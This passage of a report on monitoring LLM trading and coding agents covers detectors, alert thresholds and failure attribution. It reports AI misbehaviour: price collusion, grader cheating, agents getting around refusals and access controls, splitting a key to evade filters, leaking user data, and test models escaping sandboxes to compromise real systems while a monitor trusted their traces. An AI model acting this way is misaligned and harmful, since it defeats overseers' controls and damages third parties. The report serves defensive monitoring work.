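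A score of 0 means competitive profits, 1 means monopoly profits, and a negative score means the firms undercut each other so much that they earned less than under normal competition.

| Model | Collusion, two firms | Faithfulness, two firms | Collusion, three firms | Faithfulness, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
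| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | −1.57 | 0.33 |

GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning in both markets, yet it kept prices above the competitive level. The three-firm results are less certain because each model had only six runs, which varied widely. The faithfulness measure for those runs was also cruder because it counted a link whenever a trace mentioned another firm's price or strategy.

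Lee and Park conclude that reading traces cannot by itself protect against collusion, but they did not test how much an LLM monitor would catch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model, and its stated intention to cooperate closely matched its pricing, so a monitor with a criterion for cooperative pricing might well have flagged it. The clearer lesson is that consistency checks will pass an agent that accurately describes a harmful strategy. Lee and Park recommend checking prices directly as well.

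In trading, the same method could reveal an agent that cites news in most of its traces but whose purchases depend only on the previous hour's price rise. Each trace might report the news accurately, so checking individual facts would not expose the problem.

### When the log is too long

An LLM monitor may need to read many turns to understand one trade, and longer logs can make its judgement worse. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this on synthetic logs of an agent that paid a user's debts. They created pairs of harmless and harmful logs that differed only in the violation, such as paying the wrong person, and added irrelevant searches to make some logs longer. The monitors saw the agent's tool calls and their results, but not its reasoning, and rated how suspicious each log was from 1 to 5.

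The researchers measured the suspicion gap, which is the average suspicion score for harmful logs minus the average for harmless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to almost zero in logs of more than 50,000 tokens. In some tests with more than 30,000 tokens, monitors gave harmless logs higher scores than harmful ones. Adjusting the alert threshold can't fix that, because any threshold that catches more harmful logs will flag even more harmless ones.

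Their proposed remedy is a ledger, a list of the relevant facts that one model writes in neutral terms after reading the whole log. Another model then judges only that list. For the Norvane trade, the ledger might include the 9:50 message, the lack of any public report, the 10:15 order and the stated rationale, but omit hundreds of price lookups. In the longest logs, the ledger raised Sonnet 4.5's gap to more than 1.5 for most types of violation.

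The comparison is somewhat biased towards the ledger because Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each type of violation, while the ordinary monitor had only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. An operator who doesn't know what kind of violation to expect would probably gain less from a ledger. A neutral list can also leave out the context that makes a pattern look suspicious. The weakest model in the test gained little on the harder cases.

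Some monitors also refused to judge logs that resembled financial crime, apparently because they treated the task as a request to help with the crime. Neutral extraction prevented this. A firm should still record any refusal as a missing verdict, since counting it as a pass would leave those logs unchecked.

### Internal activations as a second reading

If a trace may omit the real reason for an action, an operator with access to the model's internals can look for other signs in its activations at the same step. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, June 2026) tested whether activations could help predict an agent's next risky action.

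The agents performed household tasks in a text-based game. Wilhelm and Kao added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished. They fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on harmless examples, cheating examples or mixtures of the two, then trained a classifier to detect activations associated with cheating.

They also measured the model's uncertainty as it wrote, using entropy:

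H = −Σ p log p

The sum covers every possible next token, and p is the token's probability. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. A third group of measurements described the context, including the previous action, the agent's progress through the task and whether a way to cheat was available.

A logistic regression combined these measurements to predict whether the next action would be bad, meaning invalid or undesirable. A narrower category covered explicit cheating. The table shows how far the ranked list's average precision exceeded that of a random order, as well as recall with a flagging budget of 20%.

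| Measurements | Bad actions: gain | Bad actions: recall | Explicit cheating: gain | Explicit cheating: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | +0.020 | 19.7% | +0.109 | 67.9% |
| Uncertainty | +0.102 | 25.7% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Activations and uncertainty | Not listed | Not listed | +0.131 | 61.4% |
| Activations, uncertainty and context | +0.164 | 30.6% | +0.111 | 60.3% |

The full combination worked best for bad actions in general. Activations alone did no better than picking steps at random, which would also find about 20% of bad actions. For explicit cheating, activations with uncertainty gave the best overall ranking, and adding context reduced the gain. Activations alone had the highest recall at this budget, but there were only 184 cases of cheating, so the difference between 67.9% and 61.4% is about 12 cases.

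The alerts' usefulness depends partly on how common each kind of action is. About 53% of next actions were bad, so roughly four in five alerts from the full combination would be correct. About 2.5% of next actions were explicit cheating, so even with the highest-recall detector, only about one alert in 12 would be correct.

A high activation score also did not always mean the agent would cheat. The version trained only on cheating examples had the highest average score, but a version trained on a mixture cheated more often. Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a general tendency that leads to cheating only in some situations. For a trading agent, useful context for interpreting the score might include an unverified message it has just read or how close it is to a position limit.

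Nobody has yet shown that this method works on live trades. The models in the study had learned to cheat from examples designed for that purpose, and results were weaker for the other model families tested. Like other methods that read a model's internals, this one is usually unavailable for hosted models.

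## From anomaly scores to alerts and investigations

Every detector described so far produces a score or a verdict, and someone has to decide which to investigate. Bad decisions are usually rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a firm's agents make 10,000 decisions a day, one of which is bad. A detector with 99% recall that wrongly flags 1% of sound decisions will almost certainly catch the bad one, but it will also raise about 100 false alerts, so its precision is just under 1%. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take one person more than eight hours.

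A second check on the flagged decisions will clear all but about one of the 100 false alerts if it has the same error rates as the first detector and its errors are independent of the first detector's. This raises precision to about 50% and lowers recall only to 98%.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly flags a share f of sound decisions, and their false alarms have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both flag the same sound decision is:

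f² + ρf(1 − f)

| Correlation between false alarms | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |

Two language models that read the same trace may both flag an unusual but legitimate trade. A check of the agent's holdings against the broker's records uses different evidence, so its errors should be less correlated with a language model's. A second statistical detector may add little if it uses the same baseline as the first.

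### Setting a threshold

The simplest approach is to flag a fixed number of decisions each day, such as 50. This keeps the workload steady, but reviewers will see 50 alerts even when nothing is wrong, and they will miss most of the bad decisions on a day when there are hundreds.

Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on test data, but that threshold can be far too low for live use. Advani did this for Trajectory Guard, using a validation set that was half anomalous. The model's precision and recall on synthetic faults imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of sound runs. At that rate, 10,000 decisions a day would produce about 500 false alerts.

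An operator can instead set the threshold at an extreme quantile of past scores, such as the level that only one sound decision in 10,000 exceeds. Even 10,000 past scores contain only about one value that high, so the estimate is unreliable. The operator can use extreme value theory to fit a curve to the highest scores and extend it. Suppose 1% of past scores are above 5, and those scores exceed it by 1.2 on average. If the tail is exponential, the threshold should be 5 + 1.2 × ln 100, or about 10.5. If the tail is somewhat heavier (a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 0.2), the threshold should be about 12.3. Using 10.5 in that case would produce about two false alerts per 10,000 sound decisions instead of one.

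Conformal p-values avoid assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The operator sets aside n decisions known to be sound and compares each new score with theirs:

p = (1 + number of set-aside scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 set-aside decisions score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.005. A system that flags every decision with a p-value of 0.01 or less will, on average, wrongly flag at most 1% of sound decisions. With n set-aside decisions, the lowest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so limiting false alerts to one in 10,000 sound decisions requires n to be at least 9,999.

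This guarantee holds only if a sound new decision is exchangeable with the set-aside ones, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. A volatile market, a new instruction or a model update can break this assumption. An operator could compare decisions made on news days only with those from earlier news days, but decisions made on the same day tend to resemble each other, so 6,000 decisions from 12 news days are much less informative than 6,000 independent ones.

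Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If an operator tests every day whether an agent has changed, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is 64%. Some sequential tests keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the operator checks.

One such test works like a series of fair bets that something has changed. Suppose a detector normally flags 1% of an agent's decisions, and the operator wants to know whether the rate has risen to 3%. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 3 (0.03 / 0.01) after each flagged decision and by about 0.98 (0.97 / 0.99) after each unflagged one. If the rate is still 1%, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the rate has risen to 3%, the stake typically reaches 100 after about 350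 decisions. CUSUM, by contrast, will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. The betting test still depends on the 1% baseline being right, so a week of heavy news could trigger an alarm.

### False alarms on days of major news

A threshold that works on ordinary days can produce far too many false alerts when major news breaks. Suppose the scores of sound decisions follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the highest 1%. If news doubles the spread of the scores, the same threshold flags about 12%, and 100 false alerts a day become about 1,200. Reviewers who can handle 100 a day would see only about one alert in 12.

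Errors also tend to cost most on these days because prices move quickly, and a wrong position can lose more before anyone closes it. In the DXAP fleet, liquidation was about six times as common in the most volatile markets as in the calmest. Raising the threshold for the day would reduce the workload, but it would also hide errors that look only moderately unusual.

A baseline that accounts for news prevents some of these false alarms. Grouping alerts by cause also saves time. If 300 agents sold after the same headline, a reviewer can check the headline once. It makes sense to rank the remaining alerts by possible loss as well as score, because a slightly odd order for half a portfolio probably deserves attention before a very odd one for $10.

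### Staged review

An LLM monitor can take hundreds of times as long as a simple statistical detector. Staged review therefore uses a fast detector to score every decision, an LLM monitor to check the suspicious ones, and a person to examine whatever the monitor flags. The table uses Advani's timings and results on synthetic faults.

| Detector | Time per run | Time for 10,000 runs in sequence | F1 |
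|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Under 1 ms | Under 10 seconds | 53% |
| Trajectory Guard | 32 ms | 5 minutes | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 557 ms | 93 minutes | 85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 603 ms | 101 minutes | 95% |

Newer models will have different speeds and accuracy, but the gap between the first and last rows is large. A firm with 10,000 decisions a day could have a language model read them all. At Robinhood's 30 million transactions a day, a model that took 557 ms would need to handle about 190 requests at once, around the clock.

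Suppose the first stage catches 95% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and the LLM monitor catches 90% of the bad decisions it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The monitor would read about 500 of the 10,000 decisions, and a person would see about 25 false alerts a day. Overall recall would be about 86%. Later stages cannot catch bad decisions that the first stage misses, so its threshold should be fairly low. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of unflagged decisions to look for bad ones that were missed.

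Filtering can improve accuracy as well as reduce cost, because irrelevant steps distract language models. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested a filter called DuoTrace on 184 failed runs. An autoencoder trained on successful runs scored every step, and a language model then read only the highest-scoring 20%, plus the steps that called them or were called by them. Across six methods of finding the faulty step, the filter raised accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

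In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) found a similar benefit from selective checking. Their method asks a model whether each agent used information from earlier steps correctly. On three sets of failures, checking only 13% to 23% of these handoffs located the faulty step at least as accurately as checking all of them. The whole procedure cost about $1.90 for 1,228 runs.

### Scoring before or after the order

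Checks such as the post-order check that Barton and colleagues tested can prevent a loss only if they finish before the order reaches the market. Later checks can use more evidence, such as how the order filled and whether other news feeds confirmed the story, but they can only limit the loss.

Checking first also delays sound orders, and waiting for a person could be expensive in a fast market. If delaying a sound order costs C and letting a bad one through costs L, holding an order is worthwhile when the probability that it is bad exceeds:

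C / (C + L)

With a delay cost of $20 and a loss of $2,000, the cutoff is about 1%, so the detector with 1% precision would roughly break even. If the loss were only $200, the cutoff would be 9%.

Shutting down an agent requires stronger evidence than holding one order. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends shutting an agent down automatically when an anomaly exceeds a set severity. The system should save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then revoke its credentials, then notify any workflows that depend on it. More than one person should have to authorise the agent's return to service. For a trading agent, revoking credentials stops new orders but leaves existing positions open, so someone else needs the authority to close them.

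### Testing a detector

Test data should come from a later period than the training data. If an operator splits past decisions at random, reactions to the same headline may end up in both sets, and the detector will seem better at handling new events than it is. An operator could train the detector on January to June, set the threshold on July and test on August and September.

The operator should also keep decisions from the same day together when calculating the margin of error, by resampling whole days instead of single decisions. Suppose the test covers 60 days with 500 decisions each, and the detector's errors within a day have an average correlation of 0.05. The 30,000 decisions are then only as informative as about 1,160 independent ones (30,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05)).

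The operator should weight errors by their cost. In the table, each false alert costs $20, and one in 10,000 daily decisions is bad.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 80% |
| Share of sound decisions flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average daily cost if a missed decision loses $2,000 | $2,020 | $600 |
| Average daily cost if a missed decision loses $50,000 | $2,500 | $10,200 |

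Detector B has the higher F1 in both cases because F1 ignores the size of the loss.

Injected faults provide plenty of labelled examples, but they can be much easier to locate than natural ones. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a model to find the step where a failure began by comparing the wording of each run's steps. It found the correct step in 90.9% of injected failures and 27.1% of natural ones. Some of this gap arose because the runs with injected faults were shorter (about six steps each, compared with 27 for the natural failures) and gave the model far more examples to learn from (6,257 versus 218).

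Guo and colleagues found a similar gap within one multi-agent system, Magentic-One, where their method located 80.9% of injected faults but only 31.0% of natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs with injected faults from its tests because existing methods already locate nearly all of them.

Injection can also leave clues that a live log would not contain. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the injected step was the only one that did not match a separate ledger in the log. They removed the ledger before testing.

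Real incidents with reliable labels are scarce. If a detector catches nine of ten known incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 60% to 98%. A firm's records of past alerts can't make up for the shortage, because incidents that raised no alert may never have been labelled. Labelling is also slow. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

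### Following an alert

An investigation traces an alert back to its cause, then finds every decision that cause affected. In an invented example, an alert flags an agent's sale of all its shares in a British company. The log links the sale to a stored note that the price had fallen by 99%, and the note to a reply from a price tool. The tool had switched from pence to pounds, so the price it returned changed from 250 to 2.50.

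The reviewer traces forward from that reply and finds 60 decisions by 14 agents that had read it or a note based on it. Only nine of the decisions were orders, but the reviewer should examine all 60 because the wrong price may have stopped an agent from trading. The reviewer should then rerun each decision with the correct price to see which ones depended on the error.

Ren and colleagues suggest testing this kind of review by injecting a known fault. Researchers could then measure how many affected decisions the review finds and how many unaffected ones it wrongly includes. No study in their survey has done this.

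Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log is not enough to tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They recommend restoring the agent's situation at the relevant moment, changing only the suspected cause in its history, and letting the agent continue.

A snapshot may not restore the situation exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 situations from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 situations when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The snapshots had not saved the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. The test used a fixed program instead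 of a language model, so it does not show how often the omission would alter an LLM agent's decisions. An investigator should still replay the original decision unchanged and compare the result with the log before testing any suspected cause.

### How often automated methods find the fault

Zhang, Yin and colleagues labelled the 184 failures in Who&When, a widely used benchmark. The decisive step in each failure is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. With GPT-4o reading the logs, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at finding the decisive step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On logs of more than 90 steps, accuracy in finding the step was close to zero.

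Later methods do much better. The best result in the table comes from combining DuoTrace with CORRECT, which compares failures with patterns from earlier diagnoses. The table also includes TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures presented in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its logs include everything the agents read, whereas the Who&When logs mostly contain only what the agents wrote.

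| Method | Benchmark | Responsible agent found | Decisive step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original methods, GPT-4o | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| BLADE | Who&When | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT | Who&When | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Agent that searches the log | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Same, with replay | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The Who&When results are not strictly comparable, because the methods used different models and only some were given the task's correct answer. TraceElephant is a more controlled test of what to log. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy in finding the step that caused the failure fell from 30% to 17%.

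*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces back from the final symptom and then forward along the path of the error. The method improved on the best earlier results in its comparison by 3.5 and 4.4 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When. However, its final stage asks a model whether a repair would have worked, without running it.

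Accuracy also depends on what counts as the faulty step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* looks for the earliest point at which a run went off course, which may come before the decisive step. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later checker if it was responsible for catching the error and missed it. If a risk agent had approved the sale of the British shares, the faulty step could be the price tool's reply under the first definition and the approval under the second.

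All these tests start with a run that is known to have failed, and none of them involves trading. Some of the methods, including BLADE and RecordRoute, always select a step as the cause of the failure. If a detector has 1% precision, 99% of its alerts are false alarms, and for those alerts these methods would select a harmless step. A reviewer should confirm that something went wrong before using these methods.

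### An auditor that cannot change the records

Ren and colleagues propose an audit sub-agent, a language model that reviews trading agents' decisions after the fact. Ordinary software keeps the records, replays decisions and reconciles holdings with broker or blockchain records. The sub-agent can read these records and results but not change them, and may draw conclusions only from them. It sorts cases, reconstructs timelines and drafts findings, each of which must cite the relevant records and state how strong they are as evidence. A person in internal audit or at a supervisory authority checks the cited records before signing off.

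For the pence error, the sub-agent could cite the price tool's reply, the exchange's price and the replay results, but it could not conclude from an agent's explanation alone that the price had caused a sale.

These rules make unsupported claims easier to spot, but a finding can cite genuine records and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A planted news story in the log could also contain instructions aimed at the auditor. Read-only access would stop the auditor from altering the log, but the story could still mislead the auditor.

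Ren and colleagues recommend using a different family of models from the one under review, since the same model could have the same blind spots. This may help less than expected, because in Ross and colleagues' tests, sharing a vendor made no significant difference to how correlated models were.

Nobody has tested the complete design. Ren and colleagues suggest starting with Alpha Arena, where the sub-agent could compare the reasons agents publish with the trades recorded on the blockchain. A second trial would inject faults into simulated trading and count how many affected decisions the sub-agent finds. The sub-agent would be worth running only if it found faults that the replay and reconciliation software misses on its own.

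## Where deployed agents are monitored this way

Nobody has tested that complete design, but some companies already search live agents' logs with simpler methods. One of the most detailed published examples is OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use.

### Coding agents at OpenAI

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI disclosed in March 2026. The company's internal coding agents can reach some of its systems and read the code behind its safeguards, which they might also try to change. The LLM monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the whole record of each session, including messages, reasoning traces, tool calls and results, and looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or OpenAI's security rules. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it gave any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity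 level, and people reviewed the alerts.

Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, no more than about one in 10,000, so people could examine each one. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work was lower. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

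The monitor mostly caught agents that went too far in trying to finish a task. Some tried to get around access restrictions, and some tried to move files outside the company. In one case, an agent tried several ways around a refusal before switching to a permitted method. OpenAI traced this partly to the wording of its own prompt. Rewording the prompt made similar cases rarer but did not eliminate them.

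OpenAI's monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. That is some evidence of good recall, but employees probably report the incidents that are easiest to see. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in live traffic.

Random checks alone would be a slow way to measure how many problems a monitor misses. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged trajectories and found nothing wrong, the true rate of missed problems could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Among 20 million trajectories, that would mean up to 20,000 missed cases. Developers can also test a monitor on faults they have planted, because they know which cases it should catch. OpenAI's latest monitor caught every case in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier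 than live monitoring in several respects.

The system also left less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups. Out of 20 million trajectories, that could be up to 20,000, and unusual setups may be more likely than standard ones to lack other safeguards.

Critics objected that OpenAI was using a model to monitor copies of itself. The monitor might share the agent's blind spots, or a scheming model might choose not to report another. One of the system's developers replied that the strongest models were the best choice on balance, and that OpenAI also checked every trajectory with several monitors, including older models. The misbehaviour seen so far was mainly a fixation on finishing the task, which gives a monitor little reason to protect another agent. This reply is reasonable for the faults OpenAI has found, but it is less reassuring about a model that is trying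 to avoid detection.

The developer also expected the monitors to detect any plan to evade them, because the models' traces revealed a lot at the time and the models had little control over what they wrote there. That argument is now weaker because GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Later incidents suggest that agents still went too far to complete tasks. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Another OpenAI agent published a secret access key while trying to obtain a different team's work, and split the key into pieces to get past security controls. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory is more likely to catch the split key than a filter that reads one message at a time, because no single piece looks like a key.

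### Google's service for other companies' agents

In September 2026, Google began a private preview of Agent Anomaly Detection, a monitoring service for agents that its business customers run. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers, similar to the staged review discussed earlier:

1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan the logs and pick out unusual sessions.
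2. A language model reads those sessions, gives a verdict and explains it.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls and their inputs.

*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent with a tool for listing a firm's stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit rule, so the anomaly is collective. The language model would have to judge whether this was a routine stock check or someone copying the catalogue.

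The built-in detectors cover misused tools, abused privileges, failures that loop or spread, agents that abandon their role, and runaway use of computing resources. Most of these categories come from a list of agent security threats published by OWASP, a non-profit that promotes software security. They only partly suit a trading agent. A loop of repeated orders might raise an alert, but the false Nvidia headline probably would not, because the agent kept to its role and used its tools properly.

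According to Pogorelec, Google is working on detectors that customers can define using ordinary language together with fixed rules. Customers would be able to test these detectors on past traffic. A trading firm could, for example, write a detector for large orders based on a single news source.

The service also has several practical limits:

- It covers only agents that customers build with Google's Python development kit and run on its platform.
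- The logs must be stored in the United States and include full prompts and responses.
- The analysis happens after the agent acts, so it does not slow the agent down but cannot hold an order.

An operator could also misread the service's list of agents. Google labels an eligible agent "monitored" as soon as the service recognises it, but no analysis runs until the customer turns analysis on. Agents that do not meet the requirements never appear in the list. A firm therefore needs its own record of every agent it runs, or it may assume that agents are being monitored when the service never analyses their logs.

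Google Cloud's overview gives no figures for precision or recall. A customer would have to estimate both, and should look most closely at what the first layer misses.

### A research system at Barclays

Both systems read logs after an agent has acted. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tested a monitor that reads a model's activations just before each step. Both researchers work in quantitative analytics at the bank Barclays.

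Their monitor first uses a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero at any given step, so a person can examine the few that are active. One simple classifier then uses the features to predict whether the step requires a tool. A second predicts whether the next tool call will be low, medium or high risk. Looking something up is usually low risk, while logging in, sending messages outside the firm or running dangerous commands is high risk.

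Tatsat and Shater trained and tested the classifiers on a public NVIDIA dataset of multi-step tool use, with two open models. The table also includes the accuracy of a program that always answers "low risk", calculated from their counts.

| Result | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whether a tool was needed | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy on the level of risk | 90.3% | 88.5% |
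| Accuracy of always answering "low risk" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk actions found | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |
| High-risk alerts that were correct | 49 of 69 | 61 of 91 |

The risk classifier's accuracy looks high mainly because most actions were low risk. The share of high-risk actions it caught, about 70%, is a more useful measure. But with GPT-OSS, it also wrongly flagged about 2% of the other actions. At these rates, if one action in 1,000 were high risk, only about 3% of its alerts would be correct.

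The other classifier could help catch omissions. When GPT-OSS worked through 760 tasks, it failed to use a tool on 34% of the steps that required one, and the classifier flagged about three quarters of these failures. It also raises many false alarms. In the main test, it predicted that a tool was needed on 23% of the steps that required none.

This classifier would probably not catch the agent that bought Nvidia shares without checking the risk limits. It predicts only whether some tool is needed, and that agent did call a tool, but placed the order when it should have run the check.

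A classifier that read the activations directly was more accurate on the same dataset, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse features because they let an auditor see what triggered an alert. Some features are informative, such as those related to passwords and logins. Others have labels such as "numbers and numerical data", which would give an auditor little idea why an agent was about to act.

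The tests of Barclays' monitor used public data rather than a live agent at the bank. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) refers to a "research setup". The monitor reads activations, so like other methods that do this, it would not work with most hosted models.

### Tighter controls at US banks

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that several large and mid-sized US banks are limiting how long their agents can work, what they can access and which credentials they hold. The banks are also keeping test environments separate from everyday banking systems and preparing to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. Some set up internal teams to examine their systems after OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems during testing.

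Most of these measures limit what an agent can do, although the banks are also trying to get better at spotting and stopping harmful activity. The two approaches can support each other. An agent that runs for less time produces a shorter log, which an LLM monitor can judge more reliably. An agent with fewer permissions also has fewer legitimate actions, so its baseline is easier to define.

Banks face a separate problem with their customers' agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that unvetted AI agents are accessing US bank accounts. A bank can log what such an agent does in an account, but the prompts and reasoning normally stay with the customer or the agent's provider. The bank could compare the size and timing of payments with the customer's history, but not with the customer's instructions.

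Neither Tatsat and Shater nor Reuters describes a regulated firm monitoring an LLM agent as it trades with real money. The more detailed evidence on live trading logs comes from the DX Research Group's study of its own two fleets and from a public contest.

### Alpha Arena's public record

In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave each of six leading models $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in the first season of Alpha Arena. It published their trades and stated reasons during the contest. The trades were also recorded on a blockchain, so outsiders could confirm them without relying on Nof1, but they had only the models' own account of the reasons.

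This is enough for some simple consistency checks. If a model wrote that it was reducing its risk and then doubled its leverage, a spectator could see the contradiction. However, a reason that matched the trade could still be incomplete or untrue.

The contest was less suitable for statistical detection. It lasted less than three weeks, so there was little history to build a baseline from. Each model also had only one account, so if one behaved differently from the other five, this might have been its usual style. The contest ranked the models by their returns, which are a poor guide to faults.

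### Break-ins during safety tests

Few real incidents are available for testing detectors. According to Mawson, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded only 30 since 2022, including deleted files, intrusions and financial transactions. Several of the best-known cases from 2026 happened while AI companies were testing their models.

In one incident, Reuters reports, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and gained access to systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and datasets) and other organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the models used an unknown software flaw to escape from a sealed environment. A sealed environment should have no outside traffic, so a simple rule could flag the first outside connection without a baseline. Separate software would have to record the connection, because a model that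 can escape its environment may also be able to interfere with logs kept inside it.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test transcripts in July 2026. The AI-assisted search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from that January.

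In a September report on the four incidents, Anthropic says the models were doing cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this error in the three cases found in July to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

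Each run's log therefore contained a contradiction, because the prompt ruled out internet access but the tool results came from the internet. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so an alert on the first outside connection would have left plenty of time to act. A monitor that reads a session only after it ends, as OpenAI's does, would have been too late to prevent the harm.

Anthropic was already monitoring its internal coding agents. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of its models, reports that agents got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without permission in fewer than 0.0002%. But Anthropic acknowledges that this monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

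Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. The four incidents involved seven runs, and a random 1% sample of transcripts would have had about a 7% chance of including any of them.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but researchers knew what those incidents looked like when they designed the search, so an incident that left different signs in the log would have been harder to find.

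The search's first stage removed about 98% of the transcripts, but if Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest in the second stage, people would have had about 9,200 false alerts to review.

### A monitor that believed the agent

Anthropic also checked whether its other monitors would have caught the three incidents it had found first.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions in real time | Reliably caught this kind of behaviour |
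| Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for autonomous actions in Anthropic's products | Would have blocked two of three |
| New monitors that read reasoning traces afterwards | Missed Mythos 5 but caught the others |

The last result is the most relevant to decision logs. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning trace that its environment was simulated. The monitor relied on these statements over evidence in the tool results and concluded that nobody was being harmed, so the trace made detection worse.

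People can also make the mistake of relying solely on what a model writes. In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to attack real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have relied solely on what the models wrote.

Anthropic reached its new view partly through replay, in which it restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the log and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

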